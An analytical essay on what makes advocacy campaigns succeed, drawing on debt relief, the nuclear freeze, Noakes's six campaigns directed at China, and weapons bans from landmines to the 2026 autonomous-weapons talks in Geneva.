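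Most of this research covers issues prominent enough for pollsters to ask about. Burstein later tried to avoid this limitation by sampling policy proposals at random, both obscure and well-known, and also asked whether public opinion reaches Congress through advocacy. On an obscure proposal, a legislator may not know what voters think until a group tells her. Campaigners probably have more influence on such proposals than on abortion or taxes, where politicians already know the polls.

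Popularity is not enough to overcome a core state interest. The nuclear freeze campaign lost despite its support in the polls, partly because most people who favoured it would not choose a president on that basis.

### Cost and gatekeepers

Many campaigns ask a government to spend money on people who can't vote for it, such as foreigners. The political scientist Joshua Busby has tried to explain when governments agree. In his study of debt relief, Busby, in *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry*, lists six conditions that may help:

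- a calm international setting
- an event that focuses attention on the problem
- credible information
- low cost
- a good match between the campaign's message and national values
- gatekeepers who support the demand

A gatekeeper is anyone with the power to block or delay a policy. Busby puts most weight on the last three conditions. He expects a demand to do well if it is cheap and matches national values. If it matches national values but is expensive, the outcome depends on whether gatekeepers believe those values are worth the money. A message that doesn't match national values will usually fail. Anti-capitalist slogans, for example, are less likely to work in the United States than religious ones.

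A campaign is much less likely to succeed when it has to satisfy many gatekeepers. If each gatekeeper has a 70% chance of accepting a demand, a campaign that needs the approval of five has only a 17% chance of success (0.7⁵). Real gatekeepers influence each other, so the drop is probably smaller in practice. Busby ranks the United States as having by far the most gatekeepers of the G7 countries. In Britain, the finance minister could approve and fund debt relief more or less alone. Having more gatekeepers also helps campaigns that want to stop a new law, because any one of them can block it.

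Campaigners who face many gatekeepers have to find a different argument for each, as Jubilee 2000 did when it used the Bible to persuade a conservative senator. But Busby's most significant finding, according to the Strauss Center's *Strauss Distinguished Scholar Releases New Book on Moral Movements and Foreign Policy*, is that some governments may never change, however strong the movement, and that others may adopt a cause despite what campaigners do.

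This explanation risks being circular, like the theory of state imperatives, unless researchers establish what the gatekeepers value before the decision. Busby accepts that their preferences may be unknown in advance and suggests first counting the gatekeepers, which gives a rough prediction.

The demands Busby calls costly are also small compared with most core state interests. He mentions President George W. Bush's commitment of $15 billion to fight AIDS, which, spread over five years, was about 0.14% of federal spending. His cases therefore show that governments will sometimes spend modest sums for moral reasons, but they are much weaker evidence of whether governments would give up a weapon they think they need.

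Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a better example of a government accepting a high cost. Parliament banned British ships from the trade in 1807, and the navy then spent about 60 years suppressing it, at an estimated cost of nearly 2% of national income a year. The abolitionists drew on a wider religious movement to reform British society. Even in this case, much of the explanation is that governments needed the abolitionists' votes in Parliament to stay in power at several important moments.

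### Mild and assertive tactics

Edwin Amenta and others argue in their theory of political mediation that no tactic works everywhere, because its effect depends on the political setting. If elected leaders support the cause and the officials who run the relevant policy are competent and sympathetic, mild action such as petitions and peaceful marches should be enough, since leaders only need to see that many people care. If either kind of support is missing, campaigners need assertive action, which threatens something politicians value, usually their seats.

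A campaign can be assertive without being disruptive. Amenta and colleagues point out that politicians are typically much more afraid of voters who might remove them than of protesters who might occupy their offices. In this sense, an orderly club of pensioners that decides a close election is more assertive than students who block a road.

The theory draws heavily on the case of the Townsend Plan. According to Brownlee, a doctor named Francis Townsend proposed in 1933 that the government use a national sales tax to pay $150 a month to every American over 60 who agreed to spend the money by the end of the month. This was more than the median family's monthly income, and the movement soon raised the proposed payment to $200. About 1,000 Townsend clubs had formed by the end of 1934, mostly in California and elsewhere in the West. Amenta's *When Movements Matter* describes how the clubs eventually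 organised two million people.

The Townsend Plan is useful for testing the theory because its message stayed much the same while its influence varied greatly over time, so the message is unlikely to explain its successes. The organisation also tried assertive tactics by endorsing candidates for Congress. Its local strength helped them get elected, and the study of state pensions found higher spending where endorsed legislators held office. But these legislators may have come from places that were already generous to the old. The study controlled for public opinion and other likely causes, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

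The promise of $200 a month helped the clubs recruit but hurt them in Congress. Opponents used the figure to turn the public against bills the organisation sponsored, though these offered much smaller pensions. Other campaigns face a similar conflict between exciting their supporters and reassuring everyone else. Mahoney and Baumgartner found that sides attracted about 5% fewer officials for every 100 news stories about their issue, so the attention that brings in volunteers may put off allies in government. The effect is small, and news coverage may just reflect how controversial an issue already was.

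Opposed campaigns usually lack official support, so on this theory they need assertive action most, but they may also find it harder to use. Amenta and colleagues describe research by Doug McAdam and Yang Su, who concluded that the movement against the Vietnam War had little influence because it could not threaten the elite and persuade the public at the same time. People who can't vote can't threaten to vote politicians out, and Amenta and colleagues think that groups whose democratic rights are severely restricted will find it extremely difficult to influence policy.

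Amenta and colleagues think that far-reaching national demands in the United States need a friendly party in power, an issue already on the agenda, a large organised following, credible arguments and a plausible electoral threat to succeed. Smaller demands, such as a hearing or an increase in an existing benefit, seem to need fewer of these.

In 47 of the 50 positive results that Amenta and colleagues collected, the size of a movement's effect depended on something else, most often which party held power. This is weaker evidence for political mediation than it seems, because it would be surprising if a movement's influence depended on nothing else. The theory is only informative if it specifies beforehand which tactics suit which settings.

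Predictions about advocacy have a mixed record. *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy* (Burstein, 2019) examined every test of such theories in 25 journals between 2000 and 2018, and found that the data fitted the predictions just over half the time. Specific predictions would seldom come true by chance, so this result is better than luck, but it does not make the theories reliable enough for planning a campaign. Researchers rarely tested one theory against another, so it is hard to say whether political mediation does better than its rivals.

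### Shocks, and the case of tobacco

Conditions can change suddenly when a disaster, war or scandal makes an old problem urgent. Busby gives the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as examples. A shock can discredit existing policy, but it does not determine what replaces it. The Chernobyl accident led Italy to give up nuclear power, but France kept using it. A campaign that has a proposal ready and some allies in office can use a shock much more effectively than one that has neither.

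A shock can also hurt campaigns by pushing their issue aside, as wars and recessions often do. But the effect is hard to predict. AIDS campaigners won a large increase in funding after the 2001 attacks. Campaigners sometimes create a deadline instead of waiting for a shock. Jubilee 2000 used the millennium, and others use summits, where leaders need something to announce.

Tobacco control campaigners won an international treaty in 2003 without any single disaster to prompt it. Alcohol also kills millions of people a year, but campaigners against it have obtained only a non-binding strategy from the World Health Organization. *What explains advocacy success in setting global agendas?* (Gneiting, 2016) reports on research that compared tobacco and alcohol, and two other pairs of health problems that caused similar harm but received different amounts of attention.

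The products are part of the explanation. Smoking leads more directly to disease, and no amount is healthy, so the industry was easier to blame. Tobacco campaigners also made good choices. They agreed to treat smoking as a matter of public health rather than personal responsibility, kept the industry out of their coalition, and developed an economic argument for governments.

The economic argument matters because cigarettes bring in a lot of tax, so finance ministries could have opposed the campaign. A campaign can avoid this by demanding a higher tax, which can raise revenue even though sales fall. Suppose smokers buy 100 packets at $10 each, of which $5 is tax, and the government collects $500. If it raises the tax by $1 and sales fall to 96 packets, it collects $576 (96 × $6), and fewer people smoke. Revenue would fall only if sales dropped much further.

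The alcohol industry learned from the tobacco industry's defeat and worked on its reputation for social responsibility. Gneiting therefore doubts that some issues are simply easy and others hard. The United States once banned alcohol, and a tobacco treaty seemed highly unrealistic only a few years before governments adopted it. He concludes that successful campaigners both pick favourable issues and make their issues more favourable. This is plausible, but the researchers chose the pairs because they already knew which campaign had received more attention. With ten possible explanations and only three pairs, they were almost certain to find some that fitted.

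### The conditions applied to two demands

The table applies these conditions to two American decisions: the money Congress approved for debt relief in 2000, which mostly suited the government's aims, and the nuclear freeze, which the administration thought would endanger the country.

| Condition | Money for debt relief, 2000 (mostly aligned) | Nuclear freeze, 1982–83 (opposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Official allies | President Clinton's administration asked for the money | Many members of Congress, but the White House worked against them |
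| Public opinion | Too little interest to affect elections | About 72% in favour |
| Cost, as officials saw it | $435 million | Permanent military inferiority |
| Gatekeepers | A few senior Republicans, some open to a religious argument | A hostile president and a Republican Senate |
| Tactics | Mild: visits and appeals from churches and celebrities | Rallies and referendums, with an electoral threat that failed in 1984 |
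| Shock or deadline | The millennium | Fear of the arms build-up, during a recession that soon ended |
| Result | Congress approved the money | The House passed a weak resolution and no freeze followed |

The freeze campaign had far more public support than the debt relief campaign, but it could not overcome the opposition of the president and the Senate. The comparison can't show which condition was decisive, because nearly all the conditions other than public support favoured debt relief, and they are not independent of one another. Officials give up less when they meet a demand that suits the state, which makes it easier for a campaign to find allies and satisfy gatekeepers. To separate these effects, researchers would need campaigns with similar demands that differed in only one condition. The closest matches so far, such as tobacco and alcohol, differ in several.

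## Six campaigns directed at China

Another way to isolate the effect of a demand is to compare campaigns that asked the same government for different things. *Advocacy under Authoritarianism*, Stephen Noakes's doctoral thesis (2011), compares six international campaigns that tried to change the policy of China's central government. All six faced the same one-party state, so differences between political systems can't explain why some won and others lost. Noakes later turned the thesis into a book, *The advocacy trap* (2017).

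He chose issues of national importance and deliberately included both successes and failures. He counted a campaign as effective if the central government enacted legislation in line with the campaign's goals, whether or not local officials enforced it. This is close to a policy win at the adoption stage, but it doesn't allow for partial wins. He then asked which of three explanations fitted best: the state's own interests, pressure from Chinese society, or persuasion by international norms.

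For the thesis, Noakes held 19 anonymous interviews in Shanghai and Beijing between 11 March and 15 May 2009, mainly with people in nongovernmental organisations (NGOs), trade associations and state bodies. It was too dangerous to look for advocates for Falun Gong or Tibetan independence on the mainland. The interviews therefore mostly informed his understanding of how NGOs operate in China, and the case histories rely heavily on published work. *The Advocacy Trap* appears to draw on about 18 interviews from 2009 to 2013, according to a review by Anthony Spires (2019).

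The third column of the table applies the terms "aligned" and "opposed" to Noakes's evidence.

| Campaign | Original demand | Relation to the party-state's interests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | Stronger protection for patents, trademarks and copyright | Aligned: reassured foreign investors | New laws, weakly enforced |
| HIV/AIDS | Better treatment and prevention | Aligned, once officials saw the epidemic as a danger to order and growth | A national programme from 2003 |
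| Death penalty | Abolition | Opposed: officials thought executions helped keep order | Fewer executions, no abolition |
| Climate | A firm cap on carbon emissions | Opposed: officials expected a cap to slow growth | Other targets, no cap |
| Tibet | Independence | Opposed: the state would lose territory | No concessions |
| Falun Gong | An end to persecution, and redress | Opposed: officials saw a rival to the Communist Party | No concessions |

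### Intellectual property and Falun Gong

The campaign on intellectual property was the clearest success. Its members were mostly companies and trade associations, such as the big Hollywood studios' association, so it was more a business lobby than a civil society campaign. China's leaders had their own reasons to agree. From 1979 they wanted foreign firms to bring in money and technology, and firms were reluctant to do so if anyone could copy their products. The government passed a trademark law in 1982, a patent law in 1984 and a copyright law in 1990, and tightened all three around the time it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

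Surveys found that the Chinese public knew or cared little about intellectual property, so popular pressure can't explain the laws. This lack of knowledge or interest may help explain why so many people ignored them. In 2011, even the staff of a fake Apple shop in Kunming believed they worked for Apple.

Falun Gong's supporters were far better organised but won nothing. Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that combines breathing and meditation exercises with religious teaching, attracted a huge following in China in the 1990s. After its followers demonstrated in Beijing in April 1999, party leaders decided to destroy it. They banned the movement that July, and police detained thousands of people. Followers and human rights groups abroad have since campaigned through newspapers, websites, lawsuits and vigils, including one in Vancouver that had lasted more than 12 years when Noakes wrote his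 thesis. In March 2010 the US House of Representatives voted 412 to 1 to call on China to stop the persecution. Noakes thinks the constant pressure strengthened Chinese officials' resolve.

These two cases illustrate the simplest of his three causal patterns, in which the state's preferences decide the result. The companies struggled to cooperate because many were competitors and didn't want to share information, but officials wanted what they were asking for. Falun Gong's supporters had dedication, money and foreign allies, but officials feared their demands.

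Officials also had little to lose by refusing Falun Gong. In an interview with Maria Armoudian, Noakes said that the party can ignore both Falun Gong and Tibet because neither much affects whether Chinese citizens accept the party. Citizens are indifferent to Falun Gong partly because state media spent years portraying it as a dangerous cult.

The two campaigns also differed in economic leverage, however. Foreign companies could invest elsewhere, and the American government could threaten trade sanctions on their behalf, while Falun Gong's supporters had nothing comparable to withhold. We therefore can't separate the effect of state interests from the effect of economic leverage by comparing the two campaigns.

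### AIDS treatment and the death penalty

In Noakes's second pattern, which he calls intercessory advocacy, outsiders nudge a state that is already open to change. His main example is China's response to HIV/AIDS. Through most of the 1990s, officials treated the disease as a product of foreign decadence, drug use and prostitution. They also had something to hide in Henan province, where blood-collection stations had pooled the blood of poor farmers, removed the plasma and injected the rest back into them. By one estimate, more than 60% of people in one village became infected.

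The policy changed sharply in 2003, after Hu Jintao became president. The government promised free drugs for rural patients without insurance, free testing, and free schooling for children whose parents had died of AIDS. Central funding reached about $48 million that year, up from $12 million in 2001. Foreign scientists and NGOs helped design the programme. They presented their findings as medical facts and avoided accusing the government of abuses, which made it easier for officials to treat them as partners.

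Noakes concludes that the campaign didn't change what the state wanted and only helped it decide what to do. The dates don't fully support this. International experts began presenting evidence at workshops in China in 1998, and the government published its first long-term AIDS plan late that year, well before the change of leaders. The experts may therefore have helped persuade officials that the epidemic mattered. The SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003 makes the experts' influence harder to judge, because it showed officials how much damage an epidemic could do.

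Fengshi Wu studied the same kind of cooperation in her 2005 dissertation, *Double-mobilization*. The title refers to international groups that work with the state while also building ties with local organisations. She found that these groups built much wider networks in nature conservation than in AIDS prevention. She argues that this was because environmental officials outside Beijing had more power to act than their counterparts in AIDS prevention, and because local environmentalists were already more numerous and better connected. Her comparison suggests that the state's general attitude to an issue only partly explains the outcome, because advocates also need officials with the authority to cooperate and local groups to work with.

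Cooperation on AIDS also had political limits. Most of the Chinese groups involved provided services such as sexual health education, condoms and medicines. People who asked who was to blame for the infections in Henan ran much greater risks. In 2002 the authorities detained Wan Yanhai, the country's best-known AIDS activist, for almost a month after he circulated a health bureau's report on the blood trade.

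Noakes's book puts the death penalty in the same group as AIDS, although he thinks the death penalty campaigners had no real influence. In 2007 the Supreme People's Court regained the power to review every death sentence, which it had partly lost in 1983 when the government wanted more executions to deter crime. The exact number of executions is a state secret, but Noakes told Armoudian that the best available information, from Amnesty International, suggested it had roughly halved in a decade. In 2011 legislators cut the number of capital crimes from 68 to 55. This probably saved few lives, because China had executed almost nobody for those 13 crimes since the mid-1990s.

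The campaign failed by Noakes's yes-or-no measure, because China kept the death penalty. Amnesty International wants no executions at all, but other members of the network also cared about smaller steps. The Dui Hua Foundation, a human rights group, welcomed the return of court review and estimated that it could halve executions, from 7,000 in 2006 to 3,500 in 2009. If campaigners explicitly asked for narrower use of the death penalty, they won part of what they demanded.

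It is unclear how much the campaign influenced the 2007 change. According to Noakes, party leaders wanted to appear both tough on crime and respectful of the law, and their slogan "kill fewer, kill carefully" suited both aims. Most Chinese people supported the death penalty, so abolition would also have been unpopular. Officials therefore had their own reasons for reform, but foreign criticism may also have had an effect. Records of how officials argued for the change would be much better evidence, but outsiders don't have them.

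### Advocacy drift

In the remaining pattern, which Noakes calls advocacy drift, a campaign scales back or abandons its founding goal because of its dealings with the state it set out to change. Co-optation involves an offer of access or recognition, but a campaign can drift without receiving either.

Tibet is an example where the state's interest is unusually easy to establish in advance. In September 1949, a month before the People's Republic existed, a newspaper editorial declared that the Communist army had to take the whole territory of China, including Tibet. The army did so over the next two years, and the Dalai Lama, Tibet's religious and political leader, fled to India in 1959. For decades his supporters demanded independence. The movement now mainly seeks greater autonomy and representation within China.

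Its members gave up their claim to a state of their own and argued bitterly among themselves over the decision. China's government gave them nothing in return. Noakes thinks they changed their goal because, after decades of refusals, independence was plainly out of reach.

The change was slow and uneven. In 1987 the Dalai Lama proposed a peace plan that avoided calling for independence, but his 1990 autobiography asked the world to help Tibetans become independent. State refusal doesn't always cause drift. Falun Gong's supporters faced an equally firm refusal but kept their original demand. Noakes suggests that people who see no chance of winning may care more about how they lose.

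In the climate campaign, Greenpeace and other groups originally wanted a firm cap on China's carbon emissions. Officials refused because they expected a cap to hold back growth. The campaigners decided that reducing emissions mattered more than how it was done, and worked with state agencies on other targets. Noakes argues that the line between the foreign groups and the agencies became blurred, and that the campaign lost control over its original goal and much of its independence.

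The targets that officials preferred allowed total emissions to rise substantially, which a cap would have ruled out. In 2009 China promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45% between 2005 and 2020. Even with a 45% cut, total emissions would rise by 65% if the economy tripled (3 × 0.55 = 1.65).

Noakes counts the climate campaign as a success, but it succeeded only by the standard of its revised demand. Scoring campaigns by their revised demands will make cooperation with the state look more productive than it was. The result also depends on when a campaign is scored. In September 2025 President Xi Jinping announced China's first absolute emissions target, a cut of 7 to 10% from peak emissions by 2035. By then China dominated the production of solar panels, batteries and electric cars, so cutting emissions threatened growth much less than before.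 The groups that gave up on a cap may have been wrong about what China would eventually accept, but holding out would probably not have led China to accept one any sooner.

Armoudian asked Noakes whether some campaigns ask for too much at first, expecting to compromise. He said he couldn't think of a concrete example. One would be hard to find, because campaigners who exaggerate a demand have good reason to hide that they did so. Without internal documents from the start of a campaign, an outside observer can easily mistake planned bargaining for drift in the campaign's demands.

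### How much six cases can show

Spires praises the case studies but finds the two main conclusions unsurprising: the state matters greatly in China, and campaigns may have to sacrifice some principles to get results. They are less obvious as a reply to Keck and Sikkink, and to other scholars in the 1990s who thought activist networks were gaining power as states declined. Noakes found little support for either view in the six cases.

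Six cases can't establish a general rule, though. Judged by their original demands, the two aligned campaigns won and the four opposed ones did not. If alignment made no difference and two of the six were going to win, the chance that the winners would be the two aligned campaigns is 1 in 15. That would be reasonable evidence if somebody had classified the demands before the results were known. Noakes knew the results, and his explanation relies partly on the party's need for legitimacy, so it is open to the same circularity objection as the theory of state imperatives.

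The AIDS campaign shows how hard it is to identify a state's preferences in advance. An official policy document of 1995 tied AIDS prevention to suppressing drug use and prostitution, and officials in Henan were covering up the blood trade. A researcher who classified the campaign in 1997 would probably have called it opposed to state interests and predicted failure, but would have called it aligned in 2004, when the government described AIDS as a matter of economic development, social stability and national security. China needed order and growth in both years, but its officials had changed their minds about whether AIDS threatened those goals.

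Noakes also moved the death penalty campaign from one of his patterns to another. In his thesis, he grouped it with Falun Gong and intellectual property, as a case where the state's preferences decided the outcome. By 2017 he had grouped it with AIDS, as a case where advocates nudged a receptive state. If the same person can reasonably place a campaign in either group, the boundary is too vague to support precise predictions.

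The target itself changed somewhat over time. The Tibet campaign began under Mao Zedong, while the AIDS programme came from leaders who wanted scientific advice and foreign investment. The difference between the two results may come partly from the period rather than from what each campaign demanded.

### Advocacy under Xi Jinping

Spires also complains that the book doesn't examine the repression of civil society under Xi, who took over the party in late 2012. Since January 2017, foreign NGOs have had to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor. The rule allows cooperation on approved subjects but gives officials a veto over which groups may work in the country. Noakes told Armoudian that the space for civil society had, if anything, become much tighter.

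Grömping and Teets (2023), in *Lobbying the Autocrat*, cite 2018 research that found Chinese nonprofits were relying less on personal connections with officials and more on expert knowledge and the media. They link the change to Xi's anti-corruption campaign and to tighter central control. An official who fears a corruption inquiry has good reason to avoid private favours but can still use a well-researched report. If this is right, some of Noakes's evidence is out of date, since he told Armoudian that knowing someone on the inside was often most of what it took to succeed.

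Grömping and Teets identify three disadvantages for advocates under authoritarian rule: advocates have fewer points of access to policymaking, rulers want less of the information that advocates produce, and the state controls society more strictly. They still think advocates can find niches, because authoritarian governments are often internally divided and need expertise and public acceptance.

A Russian case resembles China's AIDS programme. Advocacy groups in Russia used their expertise, credibility and the openings created by scandals to get important wording into child welfare reforms. In both countries, a public failure made officials more willing to listen, and experts had something useful to offer. Child welfare also probably didn't threaten anything the Russian state considered vital, so the case doesn't show that the same methods would work for a campaign opposed to state interests.

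Grömping and Teets also mention successful lobbying of authoritarian governments on corruption, industrial relations and fiscal policy, which are much closer to what rulers try to protect. These examples suggest that Noakes's view of authoritarian states may be too pessimistic, at least for domestic groups. But they were chosen to show that influence happens, so we can't tell from them how many similar attempts failed or led to their organisers being imprisoned.

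## Weapons bans, from landmines to autonomous weapons

Noakes compared different demands on one government. Campaigns against particular weapons allow the reverse comparison, because each makes the same demand of nearly every government, and some governments need the weapon much more than others. Two of these campaigns ended in treaties, on landmines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. A third has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013 but doesn't have one yet.

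### The landmine ban

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches a tripwire, and it may do so decades after a war has ended. In the mid-1990s, mines killed or injured an estimated 25,000 people a year, most of them civilians. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They wanted governments to stop making, storing, selling and using the weapon.

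The obvious venue for a landmine ban was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A review conference that ended in May 1996 agreed only to restrict mines. For example, mines had to be detectable, and those outside marked and guarded areas had to self-destruct after a set time.

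Canada then offered a way to bypass the convention. Lloyd Axworthy, its foreign minister, closed a conference in Ottawa in October 1996 by inviting every government to return in December 1997 and sign a complete ban. Austria drafted a text, and Belgium, Norway and South Africa helped run the negotiations. These middle powers, which had diplomatic weight but not the largest armies, could convene a treaty conference. The campaigners could not, but they had member groups in dozens of countries and could press each government to attend.

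At the final negotiations on the landmine treaty, in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle disputed points. The Clinton administration asked for an exception for Korea, another for antipersonnel mines that protect anti-tank mines, and a nine-year delay. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew the day before the conference adopted the treaty. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the treaty unless it got its exceptions. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty.

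Many governments wanted to sign the landmine ban partly because their armies didn't think they were giving up much. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a study of conflicts since 1940, which found that antipersonnel mines had limited military value and often harmed the side that laid them. The ICRC was campaigning for a ban, but dozens of serving and retired officers endorsed the study. That year, 15 retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

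The Pentagon saw a landmine ban as a threat to a core interest, since American plans for Korea relied on mines to slow an invasion. For most governments that signed the treaty, the ban neither served nor threatened such an interest, and many of them had little use for mines. Most governments with long, tense borders to defend stayed out. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas did not join, and neither did the United States.

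The Mine Ban Treaty did a good deal to help reduce the danger from landmines. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. Some of that decline would have happened without the treaty, because wars ended in Angola and elsewhere.

Campaigners repeated the method with cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then act like mines. When states at the CCW's 2006 review conference didn't agree to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and they adopted a treaty in Dublin 15 months later. The United States, Russia and China again stayed out. The negotiators made the ban easier to accept by exempting some advanced weapons with fewer than ten bomblets, which several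 European armies owned, and by letting members fight alongside allies who still used cluster munitions. Governments still meet under the treaty, most recently in Laos (Fruet, 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*).

### When the threat returned

No state left the landmine treaty for more than 25 years. Then Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so.

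All five governments cited the danger from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Some officials had accepted in the 1990s that mines were of little military use, but the war gave them evidence to the contrary when Russian minefields did much to stall Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Finland's parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18.

Withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty fit the idea that states give up weapons only while they feel safe without them. By February 2026, five of the six NATO members that border Russia had left the treaty, and no other NATO member had. Norway, the sixth, said in 2025 that it would stay, so a threatening neighbour isn't enough by itself to make a state leave. Norway had helped to create both this treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and its border with Russia is short and remote.

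Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland were never the landmine ban's keenest supporters. They all joined between 2003 and 2012, well after the first signatories, and Finland hesitated for years because it relied on mines to defend its long border. Campaigners probably won these governments over partly because the drawbacks of joining had shrunk and the embarrassment of staying out had grown. When the drawbacks grew again, the five were free to leave, because the treaty lets any member withdraw with six months' notice unless it is at war.

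That last condition applies to Ukraine, a member that has been fighting for its survival. In 2025 its government announced that it was suspending the treaty, though the text has no provision for suspension.

Five of the 166 members have left, about 3%, and most of the rest have shown no sign of leaving. The damage is greater than that percentage suggests, because a ban matters most in the countries likely to use the weapon. The withdrawals are also a bad sign for any campaign that wins by convincing officials that a weapon is useless, because officials can change their minds and may do so during a war, when campaigners have the least influence.

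### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews explains. A drone that a soldier steers remotely is not an autonomous weapon, but different software may turn it into one.

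Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, dates the first organised efforts against autonomous weapons to around 2009, when academics created the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Stop Killer Robots, now a coalition of more than 300 organisations, has demanded binding rules since 2013. A UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium that same year, and states began discussing the weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) soon afterwards.

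The coalition would prohibit autonomous weapons that people can't meaningfully control and those that target people, and restrict the rest. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles could presumably stay in service. This makes the demand smaller than the one on landmines, but the weapons matter far more to the armies developing them.

At the previous review conference, in December 2021, a majority of countries wanted to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The Biden administration proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. In October 2026 the Trump administration proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. American reluctance to accept binding limits has therefore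 survived a change of governing party, one of the tests for a state interest. Russia's position goes back at least as far. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported in 2021 that Moscow traditionally refuses to commit itself in advance.

Campaigners had much more success at the UN General Assembly in New York, where each state has one vote and a majority decides. The Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament and includes every member state. The figures below come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), the record of the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and Excélsior.

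| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support hardly changed in three years, but the resolutions became stronger. The 2023 resolution requested a report from the Secretary-General, while the one the committee approved on 29 October 2026 urged states to negotiate rules. The United States, which had not voted against the first resolution, voted against the latest, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Its shift may reflect the stronger text, the change of president or both. China abstained both times.

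A resolution of this kind is only a recommendation, so a government can support it without giving anything up. The government's vote is therefore weak evidence of what it would accept in a treaty.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's next review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. Several of these countries had also helped bring about the landmine ban.

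Preparations for the conference had gone fairly well. A United Nations transcript records the chair of the CCW's group of government experts telling a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The report contained elements of a possible instrument. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), 76 states were ready to negotiate, 70 of them members of the convention. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

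Campaigners didn't get a negotiating mandate. Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled for a softer verb, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference told the experts to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus, and to recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews.

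Nakamitsu called the agreement a significant achievement, and the wording of the experts' mandate has advanced. In 2021 they were to consider proposals, in 2023 states told them to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they must develop the instrument itself. But the experts must agree by consensus on what to recommend, and governments must then agree by consensus on whether to accept it, so Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

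This was a loss by the definition of a policy win used for other campaigns. Campaigners had asked for negotiations on binding law within a fixed time, and Stop Killer Robots had said in August, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), that more discussion within the convention would not be enough. They kept their subject on the agenda and got a deadline of sorts. They had been in much the same position three years earlier, when the convention committed itself to consensus-based talks until 2026, as Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023).

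### Who blocked the text

News accounts agree that Russia did most to obstruct the conference. They differ on how much blame the United States deserves and on whether other governments were hiding behind both countries. The table compares AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), Yeni Şafak's summary of a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS, and the Guardian's account as relayed in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

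| Account | Russia | United States | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Campaigners blamed it for most of the obstruction | Campaigners accused it of blocking stronger language too | Most countries supported work towards a treaty |
| Cyprus Mail | Its opposition weakened the outcome | Opposed binding rules | Israel opposed binding rules |
| Yeni Şafak, from RTS | Opposed binding rules | Opposed binding rules | Some delegations refused the word "negotiate" |
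| Antena 3, from the Guardian | Led the opposition and stalled deliberately | Reluctant to be bound, but looked for a text all could accept | Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey wanted a non-binding agreement |

Distinguishing opposition to binding rules from obstruction of the meeting resolves much of the disagreement. Russia did both. According to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, it argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and it delayed the start of the meeting by demanding limits on participation by the European Union and nongovernmental organisations. Excélsior had reported before the conference that Russia wanted to stop the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine there, so some of the obstruction may have had little to do with autonomous weapons.

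The Americans were more polite in the room but opposed the same demand. They had less need to object openly to the final text because they had already helped weaken the draft. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень* cites the outlet's own September report that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a draft UN document in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

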